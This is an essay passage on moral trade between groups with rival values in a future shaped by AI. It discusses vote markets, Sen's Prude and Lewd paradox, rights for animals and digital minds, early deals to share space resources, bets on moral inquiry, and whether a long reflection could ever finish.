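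In all three versions of the experiment, the most common result was the one the committee would have reached without trading. More than 40 percent of the students' trades changed neither trader's payoff, and many of these added to the winning side's majority, which made it harder to overturn. The students were not avoiding a harm they foresaw. In every version, the result without trading also had the highest total payoff, so the experiment could show that trading does harm but not that it raises the total.

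Markets in which people buy votes with money have a more basic flaw. A vote is worth something only if it helps to decide the result, so anyone who buys votes wants a majority of them, and everyone else would rather sell. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, show that in the equilibrium they study, whenever people trade votes, one voter ends up in sole control. That voter is usually one of the two who care most, but the others may together have more at stake. If the electorate is large enough, ordinary majority voting does better on average.

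Bargaining between leaders gives better results. Casella, Palfrey and Turban compared a market for votes with negotiation between the leaders of a majority of three and a minority of two. The minority won too often in the market and too rarely when the leaders negotiated, though negotiation was still better than no trade. This is encouraging for a settlement among a few blocs, but all five voters belonged to one of the two groups, so there were no outsiders for the leaders' deals to harm.

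Casella and Macé are most hopeful about schemes that let people move their own votes between issues without a partner. With storable votes, for example, everyone has the same number of votes and can cast several on the issue they care about most. This can help a minority that loses on every issue, which has nothing to offer in a trade because its votes never decide anything. In simulations based on a survey of about 600 Californians, storable votes and a similar scheme achieved between 80 and 99 percent of the possible improvement over deciding at random, a modest gain over the 72 to 95 percent achieved by majority voting.

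### The Prude and the Lewd

Moral traders often want to change how other people live, which can conflict with those people's freedom. The economist Amartya Sen illustrated this with a story about two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would be even happier if Prude had to.

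| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A liberal thinks each man should decide for himself what he reads. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude decides, and nobody reads it. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides, and he reads it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle it is better for Prude to read it than for Lewd to. As Econlib points out, these three judgements form a cycle, in which every option is worse than some other. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that no method of ranking outcomes that works for all possible preferences can both respect the Pareto principle and give at least two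 people the final say over one private matter each.

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested that people could escape the conflict by trading their rights. In his example, Edwin wants to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, but she would accept the judge. If she gives up her right to marry the judge and Edwin gives up his right to stay single, they can marry each other, which both prefer to her marrying the judge. Prude and Lewd could similarly agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't.

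Sen was not satisfied with this solution. Each man would have a reason to break the agreement, since Prude would rather not read the book and Lewd would like to. Somebody would have to check that Prude was reading and not just turning the pages. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) discusses a related objection, that the state would have to enforce such a contract. AI inspectors might make enforcement easier, but they would still have to watch people read in their own homes.

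Sen also doubted that the two men would necessarily want such a contract. Lewd may like the idea of Prude reading the book and still think Prude's reading is none of his business. In 1970 Sen had suggested that liberty may ultimately depend on people respecting one another's personal choices rather than on any rule for combining preferences. For groups with rival values, that would mean caring less about what happens in one another's territory, or at least not acting on that concern.

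### Should a group be able to buy control over how others live?

Victoria's deal with Paul has much the same form as Prude's with Lewd, because she gives something up to change what he eats. Most people wouldn't call it illiberal. Victoria can say she objects to the harm Paul's diet does to animals, while Prude objects only to what Lewd enjoys. But this won't persuade Paul, who thinks that animals don't count and that his dinner is as private as Lewd's reading. Groups with different values will disagree about which matters are private, so they can't easily agree to keep private matters out of their trades.

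Paul at least agrees for himself, and he can end the deal whenever he likes. A bargain between groups may have neither feature. Suppose a religious bloc offers a secular bloc ten galaxies to ban a book. The secular bloc's leaders may accept, and most of its citizens may be pleased. But those who wanted to read the book have lost a right that somebody else sold, and their children will grow up under a ban they never agreed to.

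Forbidding all such deals would also have a drawback. If the religious bloc would otherwise go to war over the book, a payment might save many lives, including those of people who wanted to read it. A compromise would be to let individuals accept payment for limiting their own conduct, provided they can withdraw, but stop leaders from selling their members' basic freedoms. If citizens could also move to a bloc without the ban, a bad bargain by their leaders would do them less harm.

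Even deals between consenting individuals may harm others once such deals become common. *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007), by the economist Kaushik Basu, looks for rules under which a government may forbid voluntary contracts. Basu bases these rules on the Pareto principle, without assuming that people have rights that matter for their own sake. One reason to forbid a contract could be the number of people who accept it. A single worker who gives up the right to practise her religion for higher pay need not harm anyone else, but if most workers do the same, employers may stop hiring anyone who refuses. Riker and Brams similarly conclude that occasional trades can be harmless even when systematic trading is not.

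Riley (2006), in *Liberal Rights in a Pareto-optimal Code*, tries to reconcile liberty with the Pareto principle by using the principle in two steps. Society first uses it to choose a code of rights, then applies it only to choices that comply with the code. Rival groups that followed this approach would agree on which rights are not for sale before they began to trade. They would give up some deals that both sides wanted, in return for some assurance that a richer neighbour couldn't buy control over their lives.

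### Animals, future people and digital minds

Legislators left out of a trade can make trades of their own, and citizens who lose a right can protest or leave. Forethought points out that much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty happened because the victims spoke up for themselves, through persuasion, protests and strikes. Chickens can't organise in this way, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Developers could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy servitude that might still be wrong, so giving such minds a vote would not help them much.

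People who don't exist yet can't complain either. They may be far richer than anyone alive today, and would perhaps gladly pay us not to use up or ruin what they will need, but they can't send money back in time. Choices made now also affect whether some of them will ever exist. Many views in population ethics hold that it is good to create happy lives, but people who are never created can't object to being left out.

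A trade reflects the interests of beings outside it only as far as the traders care about them. Suppose groups A and B disagree about who should control a holy place and whether to allow factory farming. A gives the holy place 9 points and a ban on factory farming only 1, while B cares mainly about keeping its farms. If they compete for control of both issues at even odds, the animals have an even chance of protection. If they trade instead, A gets the holy place and B keeps its farms. Both groups gain, but the animals have no chance of protection.

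The same trade would guarantee the animals' protection if A cared mainly about them and B cared mainly about the holy place. The animals' fate depends on how each side ranks them among its other concerns, and a group with mild sympathy for them may be the first to trade away their protection.

### Buying better treatment

The case for optimism is that few people want animals or digital minds to suffer, and most are just unwilling to give up much to prevent it. Ord observes that many people get little benefit from acts that others find terrible, such as buying meat from animals kept in very bad conditions, and those who object could offer them something to stop.

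The minority in Forethought's example could pay for better treatment of digital minds in the same way. Suppose an indifferent majority controls 95 of 100 units of resources, and a minority that cares about digital minds controls the other 5. If treating the minds well costs the majority 1 percent of its resources, the minority can cover the full 0.95 units and keep more than 4. If it costs 10 percent, or 9.5 units, the minority could spend everything it has and protect only about half of the minds. How well the minds are treated then depends on what good treatment costs and how wealthy their supporters are, not on how badly the minds suffer.

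Such payments can also invite extortion. And if nobody with bargaining power cares about these beings, nobody will make an offer on their behalf.

### Rights that nobody can sell

A fixed right to decent treatment would change who pays. In the example, the majority would bear the cost of 9.5 units itself, the minority would keep its 5, and all the digital minds would have protection. Ronald Coase's argument about bargaining suggests that who holds a right at the start may not matter much, because people can trade it to whoever values it most. But this assumes that the buyer can afford it, and here the minority can't afford to buy full protection, although it might never agree to sell that protection if it already had it.

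The groups could instead give the right to a trustee, who could sell some of it if the terms were good enough for the minds. This would be more flexible, but the minds couldn't dismiss a trustee who turned out to be careless or corrupt. A right that nobody can sell doesn't depend on a trustee's judgement. Casella and Macé object to letting wealth buy political power, citing the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument for keeping different kinds of influence separate. The same argument supports not letting wealth determine which beings may be mistreated.

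Fixed rights can also prevent improvements. Suppose a group offers to close half of its factory farms in return for a galaxy. A rule against any agreement that tolerates factory farming would block the deal, and all the farms would stay open. The groups could avoid this by treating the rights as a minimum, so that deals could improve a being's treatment but never make it worse than the minimum or than it already was.

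Agreeing on which beings have the rights is harder. Riley's approach doesn't settle this, because applying the Pareto principle to a code of rights requires a prior decision about whose interests count. A group that regards digital minds as ordinary software has no reason of its own to grant them rights, and will probably want something in return. Those who care about the minds may therefore have to make a concession at the start to secure the right. If the right then stayed in force, they would not have to make further concessions each time somebody threatened to create minds that suffer.

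## Should lasting deals be made before moral reflection is finished?

Groups that want permanent rights for digital minds, or a guaranteed share of space, have to negotiate before one side grows too strong to need an agreement. But that is also when they know least about what they value. Signing a permanent treaty is one of the irreversible choices that a period of reflection is meant to put off.

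Waiting can also rule out deals that would have benefited everyone involved. Forethought compares early deals to insuring a house against lightning. The owner and the insurer can both gain from a policy while neither knows whether lightning will strike, but not once the house has burned down. In its March 2026 paper, Forethought describes three kinds of deal that depend on similar shared uncertainty about who will end up with more, how much there will be in total, or what moral inquiry will conclude.

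### Sharing before anyone has won

In the earlier example of two great powers, such as the United States and China, whichever gains a decisive advantage will control 10,000 units of resources, and the other will have 1. Forethought assumes that each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase adds one point. Winning is worth 4 points and losing 0. A country with a probability *p* of winning expects 4*p* points, the same as it would get from a guaranteed 10⁴ᵖ units.

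At even odds the gamble is worth 2 points, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split of 5,000 units each is worth about 3.7 points. A country with a chance *p* of winning will accept an equal split as long as 4*p* is no more than 3.7, so *p* can be at most about 92 percent. The same is true of its rival, so both will accept an equal split only if each has between about an 8 percent and a 92 percent chance of winning.

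| Stronger country's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least its rival would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Some deal is always possible in this model, but at 99 percent the stronger country wants at least 91 percent of everything.

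Forethought argues that the two countries should settle as soon as they can. If they judge the odds sensibly, they can't expect the odds to move in any particular direction, because their estimate would already reflect any change they expected. But news will move the odds one way or the other, and a move away from even odds shrinks the amount they can bargain over by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. If the stronger country has an 80 percent chance today, and next year is equally likely to have 95 percent or 65 percent, the countries have 8,409 units to bargain over now but will have only about 6,630 on average next year.

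The stronger country might still prefer to wait. If the two always divide those units equally, it would get about 5,790 units in total today and about 6,670 on average next year. Its rival would do worse by waiting, so the rival has a reason to offer better terms now. The rival could offer 6,700 units, more than the stronger country can expect next year, and keep 3,300. If the rival waited, it would end up with about 1,850 or 4,810 units, and with logarithmic utility that gamble is worth only about 2,980.

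Deals made early may also be fairer. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that people deciding how to organise society without knowing their own place in it would choose whatever did most for overall welfare. Two powers with even odds of prevailing are partly in this position, since either could lose. Once they know who is stronger, the terms depend much more on bargaining power.

How much they gain depends heavily on the assumptions. As in the earlier examples, linear values or overconfidence could prevent a deal. If each side put its chance of winning at 95 percent, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, so no split would satisfy both.

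The outcome may also be less extreme than 10,000 units or 1. Forethought's *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (2026) gives a lead in space only about a 5 percent chance of making one side dominant, and about an 85 percent chance of producing a big advantage that rivals could still overcome. If the winner in our example ended up with 7,000 units and the loser with 3,000, the gamble would be worth about 4,580 units to each side, and an equal split would improve on it by only 9 percent. Space is just one way to become dominant, but the case for an early deal is much weaker if nobody is likely to take everything.

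The winner must also honour the deal, and a reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier promises. Such a deal is regular trade, like the two kings' division of land. It matters for moral trade because it leaves at least two groups with something to exchange afterwards.

### Insurance and bets on moral inquiry

In the second kind of deal, people insure one another against changes in total resources. Suppose Beth and Bill will each have 100 units if an AI boom opens up space and 10 if it doesn't, with even odds. Beth has logarithmic utility, so she values this gamble as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units. Bill cares only about the average, which is 55. Beth agrees to pay Bill 30 units if there is a boom, and he agrees to pay her 8 if there isn't. Beth then has 70 or 18 units, which she values as much as a guaranteed 35.5,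 and Bill has 130 or 2, an average of 66.

Moral views can also give people reason to make such deals. Someone who worries about wild animal suffering may want more resources in futures where money could do a lot to reduce it, and accept fewer in others.

The third kind depends on what moral inquiry concludes. In Forethought's example, Ava thinks there is a 10 percent chance that inquiry will show a total view of ethics, on which more wellbeing always makes the world better, to be correct. If it does, she thinks each unit of resources will do 100 times as much good. Ben has no strong moral view and values resources equally either way. Each has 50 units whatever the outcome.

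Ben and Ava make a mixed moral trade in which he promises her his 50 units if the total view wins, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. His average rises from 50 units to 50.4. The expected good she can do, counted in ordinary units, rises from 545 to about 1,040.

Ava can't do much better than double her impact with one equally rich partner, because she soon owns everything he has in the case she cares about. In a large market, she could gain more. At fair odds, each unit she gives up in the 90 percent case gets her 9 units in the 10 percent case, so she could exchange her 50 for 450 and hold 500 if the total view won. That would raise her expected good from 545 to 5,000, about ninefold. She could never gain more than tenfold, even if she thought resources would do a trillion times more good in the 10 percent case, because at these odds she can hold at most ten times as much there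 as she started with.

Forethought thinks such bets would tend to move resources towards people acting on the correct moral view, if there is one. But that depends on whether the judge, probably an AI arbiter, recognises the correct view. Its verdict would bind Ava and Ben even if it was wrong.

People making private deals also need something to stake. If governments auction claims to stars, people can bet with money they already have and use their winnings to bid. Such auctions are less fanciful than they sound. People treated the first serious proposal to auction radio frequencies as a joke, but the first American auction raised more than $600 million and later ones raised tens of billions. If a government instead gives every citizen a free certificate for a share of the stars, most future wealth may arrive as a windfall. People may be unable to stake that windfall in advance, because courts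 in most common-law countries generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

### What people may come to regret

Forethought is more worried that people will realise they should never have agreed to a deal than that they will regret how it turned out, since regret over a lost bet is no objection to betting. The first worry is why children can't take on debt or sign long employment contracts. It may also apply to an adult today who is asked to sell her share of a distant galaxy. She might sell it cheaply because she can't imagine wanting it, and later think of many uses for it, selfish or moral. If AI has taken over most paid work by then, she may have no way to earn enough to buy it back.

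Forethought cites the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. In its account, most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. The equal starting distribution did little to protect them, and a small number of insiders ended up with enormous wealth.

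People may also fully understand a deal and later change their values. Suppose the majority in the Milky Way deal, which gave up every other galaxy, later comes to value resources linearly. The Milky Way was worth 99 out of 100 points to them when they signed. If it is now worth 1 point and the other galaxies are worth 99, the deal gives them only 1 point.

Whether they should have waited depends on what they would have had without a deal. If they already had a secure half of everything, they could have kept it until they knew their own minds, then made the deal if their values stayed the same or kept a half worth 50 points if their values changed. But if the alternative was to fight for everything at even odds, they could expect 50 points whatever they came to value. In that case, the early deal was better if they thought their values were more likely than not to stay the same.

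This calculation gives the majority's future values as much weight as its present ones, which not everyone would accept. Torges imagines an AI system telling someone that if she reflected more, she would come to value a particular crystalline structure above everything else. Hearing this doesn't make her value it now. He expects that people who had reflected for thousands of years would seem extremely alien to us, so it isn't obvious that we should act on their values. If he is right, a group can reasonably sign a treaty that its descendants would reject. But those descendants will have to live under the treaty and may be strong enough to break it.

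### Which safeguards would work

A simple safeguard is to cap how much anyone can stake, perhaps at 10 percent of what they will eventually own. A Russian allowed to sell only a tenth of her privatization voucher would have kept the rest until she knew what it was worth.

A cap reduces a deal's value only a little when the parties mainly want insurance. If the winner in the two-power example has to hand over only a tenth of its resources, it keeps 9,000 units and the loser ends up with about 1,000. At even odds, this deal is worth as much to each country as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an equal split. Even a transfer of 1 percent would raise the value to about 1,000. A cap reduces the value much more for someone with linear values. If Ava could buy only a tenth of Ben's units, she would get a tenth of the gain.

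Forethought also considers requiring people to pass a test before making such deals, ideally one that measures wisdom and good judgement. But people already disagree about how much understanding to require for organ donation or euthanasia, and groups with rival values would probably disagree about what wisdom is. Whoever wrote the test could exclude people whose moral views seemed foolish to them, and nobody could force the president of a great power to take it.

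A third option is to let someone cancel bad deals afterwards. Courts already release people from extremely unfair contracts and from those signed under duress or by mistake, but poor judgement alone isn't enough. Forethought suggests broader grounds, and says the parties could name a future AI model to decide whether they had reasoned badly. The judge would have to ignore the outcome and consider only what the parties could have known when they signed. That is difficult, because the losing party would have an incentive to describe bad luck as a mistake. If a country could escape its promise to share by claiming that it had misjudged the odds, its rival would have little reason to rely on the promise.

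Goldstein and Salib doubt that groups with different values would want AI systems to enforce very strong, lasting deals between them. Liberal societies already have contracts, laws and elections, which bind people more or less tightly and for different lengths of time. This is a good objection for citizens of one country, but rival powers have fewer such tools.

Forethought's most promising suggestion may be to limit early deals to who owns resources and decide later how to use them. Groups gain from agreeing to share only before they know who has won, but they can gain from trading on their different values later, provided that each group still has something to trade. Two powers could therefore divide space now and negotiate over how to use the Milky Way when they know better what they want from it. This leaves some urgent questions open, because digital minds may be suffering long before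 the owners finish reflecting.

### Expiry dates and review dates

A deal with an end date also lets people correct their mistakes, but both sides may race to be the stronger one when it runs out. Antarctica has a different arrangement. According to ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty*, neither the treaty of 1959 nor the environmental protocol that took effect in 1998 has an end date. Changes to the protocol need unanimous consent until 2048, and after that any party can call a conference to review it. Many people wrongly believe that the environmental protections end in 2048.

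The protocol bans mining, and the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the "50-year ban" a common misconception. The ban continues unless the parties have binding rules for deciding whether to allow mining and on what conditions, according to the text in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*. If the parties adopt a change to the ban and it hasn't come into force within three years, any of them can give notice and leave the protocol two years later.

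If a deal expires and the parties can't agree on a new one, each side gets whatever it can without a deal. If the deal only comes up for review, it stays in force unless the parties agree to change it. A country that has grown stronger can then ask for better terms but doesn't automatically get them, so it has less reason to race to grow stronger.

The disadvantage of lasting deals is that mistakes last longer. A group that decides the terms are wrong needs the others' agreement to change them, and they may demand something in return. Allowing slow withdrawal gives the group a way out, but it also lets a strong party leave. The Lowy Institute warns against complacency about Antarctica, since states have legal ways to withdraw and have abandoned other long-established agreements. Mining there would also be extremely expensive, so states haven't yet had much temptation to break the ban on it.

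### Would reflection ever be finished?

People who advise waiting assume that humanity will one day be ready to decide. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection" to reach that point. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites a description by the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in which this period might last tens of thousands of years before civilisation makes decisions such as whether to spread to the stars.

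Goldstein and Salib think this proposal is either illiberal or unnecessary. Free societies grow, and growth changes them radically. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year becomes more than 350 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to spend those 200 years preparing for such a change would have to hold back growth in the meantime. They ask whether that would require bans on AI development and settling space. If the debate, elections and markets of liberal societies count as reflection, then it has been going on for centuries, and it is unclear what new process anyone is proposing.

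The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar objection, which *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes. Many small local choices, each harmless on its own, can add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could reverse in practice. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic.

*For A Deep Reflection* defends a looser version. It says Ord never meant the idea as an exact plan, and agrees that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years while people reflected. But it argues that we shouldn't let the unplanned decisions of private actors transform the universe, and that AI could do a huge amount of the thinking quickly. This version would mainly have to delay the settlement of space, which is much easier than stopping growth everywhere, though Goldstein and Salib would object to that too.

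If moral reflection were faster, people would still have to decide what to do with its results. Goldstein and Salib imagine a superintelligent AI that completes millions of years' worth of human thought in an hour and reaches conclusions that most people reject. A government could impose those conclusions, but that would be illiberal. The AI could instead argue for them in public like anyone else, but it might persuade very few people.

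Torges, in Forethought's newsletter (November 2026), concludes that the length of the reflection is a choice. It could take months if people handed nearly all of it to AI. He thinks they will have good reason to do so on questions of fact, once the systems have repeatedly proved right. But on questions of value, they would be handing control of the future to imagined later selves whose reflection they had never gone through. He also thinks an AI's prediction of what someone will choose would not help much. Either she would have chosen it anyway, or hearing the prediction made her choose it, in which case the AI has decided for her.

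If Torges is right, rival groups can't expect an AI to tell them within a few months which deals they would endorse after reflection. And if Goldstein and Salib are right that reflection never ends, it would make little sense to wait for it to finish before making any lasting deals. The groups would have to decide how hard each deal should be to change.

### Does trading help people reflect?

An early agreement to share resources can help reflection by preventing one group from taking over. Forethought argues that people who are unsure about morality should prefer a future with several value systems to one that relies entirely on a single view. With several systems, a ruler's mistake in one society need not affect all the others.

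But bargaining can also reward people for changing their values in the wrong way. Suppose one of the two powers in the earlier example trained its leaders, or its AI delegate, to value resources linearly. The gamble would seem as good to it as a guaranteed 5,000 units, while its rival would still accept anything over 100. Under Nash's rule, the first power would get about 8,600 of the 10,000 units instead of 5,000. It would get the same share if it only pretended to have these values, as long as the pretence was convincing. If both powers came to value resources linearly, neither would gain anything from sharing, and they would be left with the gamble.

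Payments can discourage moral change too. If one group pays another to protect a forest, the second group may lose the money if its members come to love the forest and would protect it anyway, so its leaders have a reason to discourage such feelings. In a bet on a moral question, Ava gains if the total view wins, so she has a reason to fund arguments for it and ignore arguments against it. But she also loses if she is wrong, so she may think harder before she signs than she would in an ordinary debate. If many people were betting, each of them would also find it harder to sway the result.

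A less obvious danger is that trade makes persuasion unnecessary. Goldstein and Salib describe a moral visionary who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs, and may die there without followers. An evangelist who preaches to everyone can spread his beliefs, but he risks being convinced by somebody else. If open exchange favours truth over catchiness, they think moral progress should result. They cite John Stuart Mill, John Dewey and Jürgen Habermas, who thought democracy improves people's views by making them argue with their opponents to get anything done. Two groups that divide the galaxies between them no longer need to argue, and each could isolate itself to protect its beliefs, as the visionary does.

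But more contact doesn't guarantee that better values will spread. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks whether good values have built-in disadvantages in competition with others, such as "locust-like" ones. A group that thought they did might want secure borders before open debate.

Fixing each group's share early would remove the largest reward for becoming greedier, because a group with linear values could no longer use those values to claim more of the total. It could still bargain harder over how each side used what it owned. Secure shares might also make debate less frightening, since a group that lost an argument wouldn't lose its territory. But its leaders might lose followers and could close the borders to prevent that. An agreement on shares could therefore include a right for people to move between territories and hear what other groups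 believe.
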